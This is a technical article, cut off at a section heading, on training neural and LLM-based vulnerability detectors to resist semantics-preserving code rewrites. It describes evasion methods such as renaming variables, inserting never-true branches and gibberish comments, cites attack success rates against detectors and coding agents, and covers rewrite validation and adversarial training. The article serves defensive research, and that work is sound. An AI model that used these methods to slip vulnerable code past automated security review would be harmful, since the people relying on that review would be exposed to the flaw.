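# Training neural vulnerability detectors to withstand evasive code rewriting

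## How learned vulnerability detectors work and why rewriting code fools them

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its developers never intended, such as leak data or run the attacker's own instructions. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, and the companion Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by type. The CVE list gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,244 for 2025. People cannot audit code by hand at that rate, so researchers have spent most of a decade training neural networks to help.

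A learned detector is a model trained to label source code as vulnerable or not vulnerable. Many such detectors stop flagging a flaw after someone rewrites the code without changing what it does. This kind of edit is called a semantics-preserving rewrite. Evasion means making a detector label vulnerable code as safe while the vulnerability remains.

### From source code to a verdict

Before neural networks, most detection tools relied on rules that human experts wrote. Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) built *VulDeePecker* to replace those rules with deep learning. It first finds the calls a C program makes to library functions, because many flaws occur there. It then traces each argument of a call backwards or forwards through the program and keeps only the lines that affect the argument or depend on it. These lines form a program slice, which can cross from one function into another. In the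 paper's example, one call to the string-copying function `strcpy` yields two slices, which merge into eight lines from two functions.

The program then strips the comments from those lines, replaces the programmer's names with neutral ones such as VAR1 and FUN1, and splits the text into tokens, the words and symbols of the language. It converts each token into a vector and pads or cuts the sequence to a fixed length. A recurrent network then processes the vectors one at a time, in both directions, and outputs 1 for vulnerable or 0 for safe. For this purpose, Li and colleagues built a dataset of 61,638 labelled pieces of code, 17,725 of them vulnerable.

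A detector's output of 1 or 0 is based on a score. *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector D that gives program q a probability Pr(D, q) of being vulnerable and flags q when that probability exceeds a threshold δ. A lower δ catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. A rewrite can evade detection by changing the score only slightly. If δ is 0.5, lowering the score from 0.55 to 0.45 is enough.

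Most later detectors examine whole functions instead of slices. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading venues and found that 88% define the task as deciding whether a single function, considered on its own, contains a security flaw.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable. (The numbers are invented, but the proportion is close to that in common datasets.)

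| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (50) | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Safe (950) | 95 false positives | 855 true negatives |

Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, here 40/50, or 80%. Clean recall is recall on samples that nobody has rewritten. The false-negative rate is the share of vulnerable functions the detector misses, 10/50 or 20%, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe functions it wrongly flags, 95/950 or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 40/135 or about 30%. Because safe functions far outnumber vulnerable ones, even a 10% false-positive rate produces more than two false alarms for every vulnerable function flagged.

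F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.43 here. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because a useless detector that calls everything safe would be 95% accurate on this set. Its drawback here is that it mixes missed vulnerabilities with false alarms, which an attacker treats differently. If rewriting turns 20 of the 40 correct alarms into misses, recall halves to 40% and the attack success rate is 50%, but the false-positive rate does not change.

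### The kinds of detector

Earlier detectors applied recurrent networks to program slices. *SySeVR* (2018) added more information about syntax and meaning to the VulDeePecker design, and found 15 vulnerabilities in four software products that the US National Vulnerability Database did not list for those products. Later detectors used graph networks. *Devign* (2019) represents a function as a graph whose edges show which statements control which others and where data flows. The network passes information along the edges and then assigns one label to the whole graph. This makes the program's structure explicit, but requires a tool that can parse the code properly.

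Code transformers largely displaced both. A transformer such as UniXcoder or LineVul is first trained on a large body of general code, then fine-tuned (trained further) on functions labelled vulnerable or safe. Its input is the text of the function, almost unchanged. Larger language models can be fine-tuned in the same way or simply given the task in a prompt. Prompting alone worked badly at first. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 5.3% for GPT-4o on the PrimeVul benchmark, against 4.4% for random guessing and 20.7% for a fine-tuned UniXcoder with 125 million parameters.

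GPT-4o is now an old model, but the change in method since then matters more. An agent couples a language model with tools for searching files and running code. It investigates a whole repository, whereas a classifier labels a fixed fragment. Bajaj and colleagues divide the agent's work into five phases: survey the target, choose which kinds of flaw to look for, form hypotheses, verify them, and pass on the confirmed flaws for reporting or repair. Verification can be strict, as in *Revelio* (2026), an agent system for memory errors in C and C++ that reports a flaw only when a test input reproducibly triggers it.

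Agents do well when they can run the code. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Claude Code with GLM-5.3 reproduces 84.5% of the real vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark. Agents do much worse when they can only read the code and must trace the complete path to the flaw. On the hardest cases in *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best pairing of model and agent software, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenHands, located 23% of the published vulnerabilities.

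### A rewrite that leaves the flaw in place

The following C function copies data from a network packet into a buffer of 64 bytes. The sender of the packet controls `length`.

```c
void read_packet(const char *packet, size_t length)
{
    char buffer[64];
    memcpy(buffer, packet, length);
    process(buffer, length);
}
```

Nothing compares `length` with 64. A longer packet overruns the buffer and overwrites whatever lies next to it in memory. Here is the same function after two semantics-preserving rewrites, a renaming of the variables and the insertion of a branch that can never run:

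```c
void read_packet(const char *a, size_t b)
{
    char c[64];
    if (0 == 1)
        return;
    memcpy(c, a, b);
    process(c, b);
}
```

The rewritten code still has the flaw. Renaming `length` to `b` doesn't matter because the compiler turns either name into the same storage location. The early `return` never runs because zero never equals one, so every call still reaches the copy, and a 100-byte packet overruns the buffer in both versions. A real fix, such as `if (length > 64) return;`, looks much like the useless branch. A detector that has learned to associate an early `return` with safety, without evaluating its condition, would confuse the two.

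*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) defines two kinds of code edit by their effect on the true label. Let g(c) be the true label of a piece of code c, 1 if it contains a vulnerability and 0 if not. An edit t is semantics-preserving on a set of code if g(t(c)) = g(c) for every c in the set, and label-inverting if g(t(c)) ≠ g(c) for every c in the set. A detector that has learned what it should will keep its prediction after a semantics-preserving edit and change it after a label-inverting one. The second requirement is needed because a model that gave every function the same answer would meet the first perfectly.

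### Why the verdict changes anyway

Training rewards a model for predicting labels, so the model will use any feature of the data that predicts them, including features that have nothing to do with security. *VISION* (2025) defines a spurious correlation as a statistical association between an input feature and the label that reflects no causal relationship. For instance, if code from a project with many recorded flaws often uses certain variable names, a model can learn to predict flaws from those names. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes ordinary tokens that come to trigger a particular prediction because of bias in clean training data, without anyone having planted them.

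Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) tested for this directly in *Are We Learning the Right Features?* They trained five detectors on SARD, a public collection of C and C++ test programs, and then edited the programs in controlled ways. One edit added a never-true condition with a `return`, as in the example above, to the start of each function. Recall fell by 29% for DeepWukong and 21% for ReVeal, both graph detectors. The edit hardly affected a third detector, DeepDFA, because it uses only data flow, which the dead branch does not change.

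The training data may explain this. In 326 files, Das and colleagues found that SARD's "repaired" programs contain such never-true conditions, so dead branches were associated with the label "safe". A network could score well by learning that association, and adding a dead branch to vulnerable code would then push its verdict toward "safe". This may not be the whole explanation, because ReVeal reacted similarly on a second dataset, drawn from the real projects FFmpeg and QEMU.

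Their other result is in some ways worse. When they altered the flawed code but kept the flaw, only about 2% of verdicts changed, but when they altered it to remove the flaw, about 84% of the "vulnerable" verdicts did not change either. LineVul kept its verdict under every edit of both kinds. The verdicts were stable because they did not depend on the flaw, not because the models were robust. Risse and Böhme had earlier found the same failure in six other models, which could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

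To test how far a model can get on irrelevant features alone, Risse and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the count of each word in a function, without the order or structure of the code. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on the BigVul dataset, where the best published detector had 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, against 0.68. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, against 0.48. The experiment shows that word counts alone are enough to score close to the best detectors on two of the most popular datasets. It does not prove that the published detectors count words, and the DiverseVul result gives reason to doubt that they rely on word counts alone.

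Much of the detectors' apparent skill disappeared on stricter data. The PrimeVul benchmark removes duplicates, cleans up labels, and tests on later code than it trains on. According to *Security Is Relative* (2026), the F1 of some pre-trained code models fell from above 0.60 to below 0.05 on PrimeVul. Weissberg and colleagues got an F1 of about 0.20 from the best fine-tuned models on the same benchmark, then matched it with a classifier given only 23 simple measurements of each function, such as the number of loops or `goto` statements. The number of local variables alone gave over 90% of that classifier's F1.

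Weissberg and colleagues also looked for a causal link between the 23 measurements and the models' predictions. For each function in the benchmark, they fetched the preceding and following versions from the project's history and compared the change in a model's prediction with the change in the measurements. The measurements accounted for 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's predictions, 38% for PDBERT, 25% for LineVul, and close to zero for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which have about seven billion parameters each. The researchers suspect that these two larger models rely on other simple features, since they detect flaws no better. The percentages are rough because real commits change several things at once, but they are consistent with the rewriting experiments. If a prediction depends partly on the number of variables or branches, an edit that changes that number can change the prediction.

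There is reason to expect this from any detector that sees one function at a time, because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on code outside it. In the example, the overflow is real only because some caller passes on a length that the sender controls. If every caller checked the length first, the same function would be safe. Risse and colleagues examined 300 functions labeled vulnerable and confirmed 151 real vulnerabilities by hand, and in all 151 they needed information from outside the function to decide. A missing check inside the function is legitimate evidence that a good model would use, but it seldom shows whether the function is vulnerable, so the model also learns to rely on whatever else correlates with the label. It can then reach a correct verdict based on the wrong lines, as *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection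 Models* (2025) illustrates.

Agents can read a function's callers, so they don't have this limitation, but they are still sensitive to how the code is written. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar et al., 2026) reports that mean success across a group of current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2, fell from 32.8% to 19.1% when the code was rewritten without changing its behavior.

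### How code differs from images

The best-known adversarial examples are images. An attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a panda very slightly, and a classifier that had labelled it correctly now labels it as something else. Because pixel values vary almost continuously, the attacker can use the model to compute which direction of change increases its error most, then change the pixels slightly in that direction. The result is still a valid image, and if the change is small enough, a person sees no difference.

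Code can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, because there is nothing halfway between two variable names or between a `for` loop and a `while` loop. Most random changes to a program's text also break it. To be useful to an attacker, the rewritten program must compile, behave as before, and still contain the vulnerability. Li and colleagues, in their 2021 work on robust detectors, point out that this combined requirement has no counterpart in domains such as image or speech recognition. An attacker therefore searches among the rewrites that meet it, using the gradient at most as a hint about which one to try.

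The size of a change is also a poorer guide to its effect in code than in images. A small change to an image normally leaves the right answer the same, and defences for image classifiers rely on this. In code, changing a single character can introduce a vulnerability. Bajaj and colleagues describe a memory overflow in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, that came from one inverted comparison and shipped in macOS from September 2023 until March 2026. Renaming every identifier, by contrast, alters nearly every line without changing what the program does. A detector therefore has to ignore edits that preserve behaviour and respond to those that change it, whatever their size.

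## Choosing the attacker and building rewrites that keep the vulnerability

Before hardening a detector, a defender has to decide which attacker it should withstand. A description of that attacker, called a threat model, covers what the attacker wants, which rewrites they may use, how many they may combine, and what they can learn about the detector. Any robustness figure holds only for the threat model under which it was measured.

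The choice of attack can reverse a ranking of detectors. In *AdvCodeGen*, Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked six fine-tuned detectors on the BigVul dataset. GraphCodeBERT was the weakest under ALERT, an older attack that only renames identifiers. ALERT's success rate was 52% on GraphCodeBERT and less than 3% on each of the others. Under their own attack, which also restructures the code, GraphCodeBERT was the strongest, with a success rate of 14% compared with 66% to 82% for the other five.

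### What the attacker wants and may change

Li and colleagues, who introduced the ZigZag training method in a 2021 study, write M for the set of all semantics-preserving rewrites, M_A for those the attacker has and M_D for those the defender has. To evade detection, the attacker applies up to k rewrites from M_A to a vulnerable function that the detector flags. The defender could not train on rewrites that are in M_A but not in M_D.

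Some researchers also count the opposite error, in which a rewrite makes safe code look vulnerable. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack, STRIKE, succeeded on 98.9% of the functions that a fine-tuned CodeBERT had classified correctly. Nearly half of those functions were safe. Only the success rate on vulnerable code measures evasion. In this case it was 99.2%, close to the 98.5% for safe code, but a combined figure could hide a large difference between the two rates.

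The limits on permitted edits should depend on who will see the code. Li and colleagues rule out obfuscation because users may refuse obfuscated code from a stranger. Duan and colleagues want rewrites that look natural, and had 12 experienced programmers rate 330 pairs of original and rewritten code. Both limits make sense if a person will read the result. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, instead study automated checks that pass or block a code change with no human involved. There, an attacker can add a comment full of gibberish without penalty, so a defender who tested only natural-looking edits would underestimate the threat.

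### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to the text should lower the score most, while one who sees only scores has to try edits and watch the result. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and four successive rewrites bring the score from 0.90 to 0.75, 0.62, 0.54 and 0.45. The attacker can see from each new score that the edits are helping. Duan and colleagues' attack works from scores and needed about 1,500 queries per function against CodeBERT and 700 against CodeT5, so a limit on queries would hinder it.

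Jung and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts. Such an attacker would see "vulnerable" after each of the first three rewrites and learn nothing about which ones had helped. Their system picks applicable rewrites at random, up to four in a row, and still reached an average attack success rate of 51% across the six detectors and two datasets.

A detector that explains its verdicts gives attackers more information than one that reports only the verdict. Developers want to know which line or variable looks suspicious, but this also shows an attacker where to edit. Sun and colleagues' renaming attack first targets the identifier that the detector flagged.

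Attacking a model directly can take a lot of computing time, even when its weights are available. Sun and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as an intermediate case because its weights are public, but optimising one kind of edit against it takes about 20 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The attacker can instead prepare the edit on a smaller model and reuse it against the larger one. This also works against some models whose weights are hidden.

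### Five families of rewrites

| Family | Example | Effect on the compiled program | What needs proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Rename a local variable | None, apart from debugging data | The new name clashes with no other |
| Comments and preprocessor text | Add a comment or a disabled block | None, apart from recorded line numbers | The block stays disabled in every build |
| Unreachable code | Add a branch that never runs | Usually none if the compiler can see that the condition is false | The condition is false for every input |
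| Restructured control flow | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | Often different | Both versions take the same steps on every input |
| Split functions | Move part of a function into a new one | Usually different | Values pass correctly between the parts, and the flaw can be located |

A defender can often check rewrites from the first two families with little effort by compiling both versions with the same settings, leaving out debugging data, and comparing the output files. If the files match byte for byte, the rewrite changed nothing in that build. A mismatch proves little by itself. For example, C's `assert` records its line number, so inserting a comment above it can alter the file without affecting what the program computes.

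Restructuring is harder because a small oversight can change what the program does. In a `for` loop, `continue` skips to the next iteration but still advances the counter. A careless conversion to `while` puts the counter update at the end of the loop body, where `continue` skips it, and the program may then run forever.

One of the 19 rewriting rules in AdvCodeGen can create a vulnerability. It turns `if (C1) A1; else A2;` into a `switch` that runs A1 when C1 equals 1 and A2 otherwise, but C treats any non-zero value as true. Suppose a program rejects a request if `flags & 4` is true and accepts it otherwise. `flags & 4` evaluates to 4 or 0, never 1, so the rewritten program accepts every request.

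Another rule can remove a vulnerability. It rewrites the comparison `x + y > z` by multiplying x and z by 2.0 and then by 0.5. Suppose x is 4 billion, y is 1 billion and z is a limit of 1 billion, all stored as 32-bit unsigned integers. The sum is too large for 32 bits and wraps around to about 705 million, so the original check wrongly lets it through. Multiplying by 2.0 converts the calculation to floating point, which can hold 5 billion, so the rewritten check works. Jung and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o-mini to apply the rules, so the code it writes may avoid both mistakes, but the rules as printed do not.

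Splitting a function also complicates labeling, since most detectors label one function at a time. Li and colleagues show a function with an integer overflow, CVE-2012-0849, after a tool moved parts of it into two new functions. The program is still vulnerable, but the label may now belong on a different function. To determine which one, the researchers marked each vulnerable line in the original and traced it into the rewritten version.

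Some restructuring can be formally proven to preserve a program's behavior. Control-flow flattening, for example, replaces a program's nested branches with a single loop that selects the next block to run. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng et al., 2025) notes that earlier researchers had formally verified this transformation in CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Most rewriting tools for detector research have no such proof.

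### What an invalid rewrite does to the results

A rewritten function inherits the original's label. If the rewrite has removed the flaw, the label "vulnerable" is wrong, and a correct prediction of "safe" is counted as a successful attack. Suppose an evaluator rewrites 500 correctly flagged functions and the detector classifies 100 of the results as safe, an apparent attack success rate of 20%. If 60 of those 100 no longer contain the flaw and all the other rewrites are valid, the true rate is 40 out of 440, or about 9%.

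Training on the same 60 functions would teach the detector to flag repaired code. Adversarial training makes this worse because it selects the rewrites on which the model's error is highest. A good detector gives repaired code a low score, which counts as a large error if the label is still "vulnerable". An attack that searches for low scores also favors repaired code. Against a perfect detector, every apparent success would be an invalid rewrite. The share of valid rewrites can therefore be much higher in a random sample than among the successful attacks.

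Published rewriting rules do not always preserve behaviour as described. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 transformations in 28 publications, all described as preserving behaviour. Variable renaming was the most common, used in 25 of the 28. They implemented 39 transformations from four publications that had shared suitable code, applied them to functions from the Devign dataset, and inspected up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

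Some rewriting rules failed because of ordinary bugs. One rule moved the declaration of a loop counter inside the first loop, which left a second loop using a variable that no longer existed. A renaming rule did not handle assembly code embedded in C. Other rules came from work on disguising a programmer's style and needed a whole source file, but Devign supplies a single function.

Hort and colleagues discarded a rule after one confirmed error, so some of the 23 discarded rules may produce correct code most of the time. A rule that fails on isolated Devign functions may have worked on the data its developers used. The result therefore doesn't show that most earlier robustness experiments were wrong. The 16 surviving rules could also be faulty, because a rule that corrupts one function in ten has a 12% chance of passing 20 inspections.

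Valid rewrites from the 16 remaining rules still changed 49% of the predictions of two fine-tuned detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, about equally in each direction. Voting over the rewritten versions did not make either model more accurate.

### How other researchers checked their rewrites

Manual inspection is the most direct check, but it takes the most time. Li and colleagues picked 200 vulnerable programs at random and had experts confirm that the rewritten versions contained the same vulnerabilities. This took about 105 hours, or roughly half an hour per program. At that rate, checking all 6,803 programs in their collection would have taken around 3,600 hours.

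A sample can be enough if it is large and well chosen. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) describes a manual check of 381 samples from a set of 38,692. For 95% confidence and a margin of error e, the standard formula gives a starting size of n₀ = 1.96² × 0.25 / e², which is 384 when e is 0.05. Correcting for a population of N gives n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), which rounds up to 381. But a five-point margin is too loose for finding one bad rule among many. If 39 rules produced equal numbers of samples and one rule was always wrong, only 2.6% of all samples would be bad. Inspecting each rule separately, as Hort and colleagues do, suits this problem better.

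Sun and colleagues automated their checks in three stages. They first tested rules specific to each edit, such as whether a new name clashed with an existing one. They then ran Tree-sitter, a parser that can handle incomplete code, and accepted a rewrite if it had no more syntax errors than the original. They compared the two because a function taken out of its project often refers to types defined elsewhere. Finally, they ran the compiler gcc on 1,434 functions that could compile alone and that the detector CodeAstra had correctly flagged.

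Every added comment, preprocessor edit and dead branch passed the compiler, but only 90.9% of the renamings did. The other 131 clashed with names from standard header files, such as `size_t` and `malloc`. The parser had accepted about 98% of renamings for the same detector because name clashes are not syntax errors. Sun and colleagues counted the 131 as failed attacks, which keeps their success rates conservative. They do not claim that the rewritten programs behave identically to the originals when run, and gcc only checked the code without building a program from it.

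Jung and colleagues went as far as running tests, but on different code. BigVul and Devign have no unit tests, so they applied their rewriting system to 160 short C++ exercises from the HumanEval-X benchmark:

| Rewrites in a row | Programs that compiled | Programs that passed their tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| 2 | 157 of 160 | 147 of 160 |
| 3 | 152 of 160 | 145 of 160 |
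| 4 | 153 of 160 | 149 of 160 |

The mean compile rate is 97.2%. Jung and colleagues report an average unit-test pass rate of 91.9%, but that is the figure for two rewrites, and the mean of all four rows is 93.9%. After two rewrites, ten programs compiled but failed their tests, so compiling is not a sufficient check. The exercises are also short and contain no known vulnerabilities. The vulnerable functions behind AdvCodeGen's attack success rates were checked only with a parser, and nobody knows how many kept their flaw.

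Duan and colleagues tested rewritten code directly for the flaw. They used Juliet, a collection of small artificial C programs that are complete enough to run. They put each rewritten function back into its program and compiled it with a sanitizer, which adds instructions that report memory errors as they happen. A vulnerable program had to produce the same category of error as before, and a safe one had to finish normally with the same output.

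About 88% of the cases gave a clear result, and 98.4% to 98.8% of those kept the original outcome. Counting only confirmed cases lowered the attack success rate against CodeBERT from 98.8% to 97.6%, so invalid rewrites explain very little of this attack's success. This may not hold for stronger detectors, because the ones in this experiment classified only about 64% of the original code correctly, and the search rarely needed to remove a flaw to change their predictions.

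### A validation procedure

These checks work best in order of cost, so that the cheap ones reject most of the bad rewrites before the expensive ones begin.

1. **Check the rule's conditions.** Look for name clashes, embedded assembly, `continue` statements and anything else that the rule cannot handle. Skip the function if there is doubt.
2. **Parse the result.** Reject it if it has more syntax errors than the original.
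3. **Compile it in its own project.** Use the real headers and build settings. If the compiled file is identical to the original, the remaining steps are unnecessary for that build.
4. **Compare behaviour.** Run the project's tests on both versions, then feed both the same large set of generated inputs and compare the outputs.
5. **Trigger the flaw.** Run an input that is known to set it off, and confirm that the rewritten program fails in the same way. If no such input exists, trace the vulnerable lines and have an expert check that an attacker can still reach them.
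6. **Keep the undecided cases separate.** Report how many there were, and calculate the attack success rate from the confirmed ones.

Step 5 needs its own definition of "the same behaviour". In C, writing past the end of a buffer is undefined behaviour, which means the language standard doesn't define what happens next. The original might crash immediately, while a valid rewrite corrupts another variable and keeps running. Comparing outputs would then reject the valid rewrite, so Duan and colleagues compared the category of error for vulnerable programs.

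Zhu and colleagues carried out most of this sequence on real projects. They rebuilt each rewritten project, ran its test suite, and compared its outputs with the original's on inputs collected during 48 hours of fuzzing (running a program on automatically generated inputs). Finally, they replayed an input known to trigger the vulnerability. When a check failed, they returned the errors to the coding agent that had written the change and had it try again. They acknowledge that these checks don't prove the two versions equivalent, because programs can agree on every input tried and still differ on another.

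The procedure also limits which data a defender can use. Many functions in the common datasets have no working build, tests or triggering input, so they can't get past the second step. For those functions, the safest choice is to limit rewrites to names, comments and obviously dead branches. Duan and colleagues' static checks support this choice, since 7.4% of the rewritten control structures failed the check or gave no clear result, compared with 0.4% of the renamings.

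### Combining one, two or three rewrites

An attacker who applies four rules in sequence, choosing each from a set of 19, has 19⁴, or about 130,000, possible sequences, before choosing where in the function to apply them. No evaluator can try them all, so the threat model has to set a budget.

A 2026 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington compared the effects of one, two and three rewrites on ten detectors from four architectural families. The test data came from Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul, and the rewrites included renaming, dead code and restructured control flow. Detectors that process code as tokens got worse under renaming and under combined rewrites, while those that use only its structure hardly changed. A second experiment added rewrites one at a time until the detector's prediction changed, and for token-based models the first rewrite was often enough. Testing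 with a single rewrite will therefore expose the weakest detectors, but finding the limits of the others requires more rewrites.

In the thesis, inserting dead code improved performance on Devign and reduced it on BigVul, so a result from one dataset may not hold on another. The thesis also includes a case study of the graph detector DeepWukong, in which each rewrite broke the processing pipeline at a different stage. An evaluator should record these failures separately, because failing to process a file is different from classifying it as safe.

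Combining rewrites also matters for agents. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex agent software, to find and trigger known flaws, which is harder than labelling a function. It succeeded on 63.3% of the tasks with the original code, but on an average of 34.4% with one rewrite, 26.7% with two and 20.0% with all three. The researchers confirmed after each step that the flaw was still there.

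Testing each rewrite alone can mislead. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, had a 26.7% success rate on the original code. One rewrite raised the rate to 30.0% and another lowered it to 23.3%, but the two together lowered it to 16.7%. An evaluator who tested them only separately would have discarded the first as harmless.

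## Training on rewritten code

During ordinary training, a detector estimates the probability that each function in the training set is vulnerable. The training algorithm measures the error as a number called the loss and adjusts the detector's weights to reduce it. Robust training does the same with rewritten versions of the code. In its strictest form, it uses whichever valid rewrite currently causes the largest loss.

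Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, adapted this idea from image classifiers to code. Applied to a detector, the objective is:

min over θ of E [ max over s ∈ Sₖ(x) of L(θ, s(x), y) ]

- θ stands for the detector's weights.
- x is a function and y its label, 1 for vulnerable or 0 for safe.
- Sₖ(x) is the set of all valid sequences of up to k rewrites of x, including the empty sequence, which leaves x as it was.
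- s(x) is the code after applying one of those sequences, s.
- L is the loss. If the detector gives the code a probability p of being vulnerable, the usual loss is −ln p for a vulnerable function and −ln(1 − p) for a safe one.
- E is the average over all the code that the detector might meet. Nobody has all of that code, so in practice training averages over a dataset, as Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, explain.

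The maximum is over the attacker's choice of rewrite, and the minimum is over the defender's choice of weights. The label y stays the same because every rewrite in Sₖ(x) preserves the program's behaviour. The objective therefore never compares a flaw with its repair. Contrastive training on repaired code adds that comparison.

### Average loss and worst loss

In this example, an attacker can choose from only five rewrites of `read_packet`, the vulnerable function shown earlier. The table gives invented scores for a detector before robust training and for two models trained from it, with the loss in brackets. Model A was trained to reduce the average loss and model B to reduce the largest. The threshold is 0.5, so a loss above −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, is a miss.

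| Rewrite | Before | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the variables | 0.90 (0.11) | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.70 (0.36) |
| Add a comment | 0.85 (0.16) | 0.96 (0.04) | 0.70 (0.36) |
| Copy `length` into a second variable | 0.80 (0.22) | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.68 (0.39) |
| Put the `memcpy` call inside `if (1)` | 0.75 (0.29) | 0.94 (0.06) | 0.66 (0.42) |
| Add a `return` that never runs | 0.20 (1.61) | 0.30 (1.20) | 0.60 (0.51) |
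| **Average loss** | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| **Largest loss** | 1.61 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

Average-loss and worst-loss training differ in how much each rewrite contributes to an update. With this loss, a vulnerable sample with score p pushes the detector's raw output (the number it computes before converting it to a probability) upwards with strength 1 − p. Before robust training, the strengths are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.80. An average-loss update divides each strength by five, so the unreachable `return` contributes 0.16 and the other four rewrites together contribute 0.14. Nearly half of the update therefore goes towards raising scores that are already above the threshold. A worst-loss update uses only the version with the unreachable `return`, at its full strength of 0.80.

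Model A has the lower average loss, but it misses the version with the unreachable `return`, and an attacker needs only one version to get through. Model B flags all five, though with less confidence than model A on the first four. The gap between average and worst-case performance grows with the number of rewrites. If one rewrite in a thousand evaded a detector, its recall on random rewrites would be 99.9%, but an attacker who found that rewrite would still succeed.

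### Approximating the worst case

Real functions have far more than five valid rewrites. The number of possible rewrite sequences grows quickly with their length, and most kinds of rewrite also require choosing a name or text. With 10,000 candidate names, a function with three parameters has about a trillion possible renamings. Code also changes in discrete steps, so a search can't simply follow a gradient from one version to another.

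Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the worst sequence of rewrites is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with input size. The proof uses an artificial rewrite and extremely long sequences. This result makes a fast general method unlikely, but it has little bearing on a search over one to three rewrites, where the main obstacle is the number of candidates.

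Random augmentation is the substitute that needs the least computation. It adds rewritten copies to the training set without checking their loss, so training minimizes the average loss over rewrites instead of the maximum. In *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2024) tripled a training set drawn from BigVul, using natural-looking rewrites such as negating an `if` condition and swapping its branches. F1 on unmodified code rose from 59.1% to 74.6% for CodeBERT and from 47.8% to 71.4% for GraphCodeBERT, but hardly changed for UniXcoder and PDBERT.

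Qi and colleagues did not test those detectors on rewritten code. A year later, *NatGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used very similar rewrites to attack detectors without this training. After the rewrites, ReVeal missed 53% of the vulnerable functions it had previously flagged, ReGVD missed 36% and UniXcoder missed 13%.

A stricter method samples m rewrites of each function, calculates the loss on all of them, and trains on the one with the highest loss. Calculating a loss takes roughly a third of the computation of a full training step, so with m = 10 each step takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary one. The sample can still miss rare rewrites that fool the detector. If these make up 1% of the valid rewrites, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 90% of the time.

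Gradient-guided training searches for rewrites that raise the model's loss instead of choosing them at random. Before training, Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied each kind of rewrite to every function, leaving a placeholder where a new name or piece of text would go. During training, they used the gradient to estimate which token would raise the loss most and put it in the placeholder. Because the rewrites were applied beforehand, the slow program-analysis tools didn't have to run during training.

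The comparison tested the methods on two models that predict a Java method's name from its body, not on vulnerability detectors. One model was a recurrent network, and the other was code2seq, which reads paths through the program's syntax tree. "Attacked" means measured after a gradient-guided attack with one rewrite.

| Training | Recurrent: clean F1 | Recurrent: attacked F1 | code2seq: clean F1 | code2seq: attacked F1 |
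|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 | 24.6 |
| Random augmentation | 38.8 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 23.4 |
| Worst of randomly filled rewrites | 40.0 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 |
| Gradient-guided | 40.7 | 32.0 | 43.6 | 31.6 |

Gradient-guided training improved code2seq's performance under attack by seven points, while random augmentation did not help. Training against single rewrites also helped against sequences of five rewrites. On another Java dataset, a five-rewrite attack reduced the recurrent model's F1 to 9.8 after ordinary training and to 29.7 after gradient-guided training.

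The gradient accurately predicts the effect of a change only when the change is tiny. Replacing one token with another is a large change, so the estimate can pick the wrong token. The method also chooses tokens only for places in the code that someone has prepared, so training leaves out any restructuring that isn't on the list of rewrites.

A model can also overfit to the search method that produced its training examples. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) reports this problem in three detectors fine-tuned on adversarial renamings. CodeBERT correctly classified 92% of the examples from four known renaming attacks, but only 73% of those from an unfamiliar one. CodeGPT's accuracy fell from 88% to 66%, and PLBART's from 88% to 82%. All five attacks only rename identifiers, so a different way of choosing names was enough to lower accuracy.

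### Perturbing the vectors behind the names

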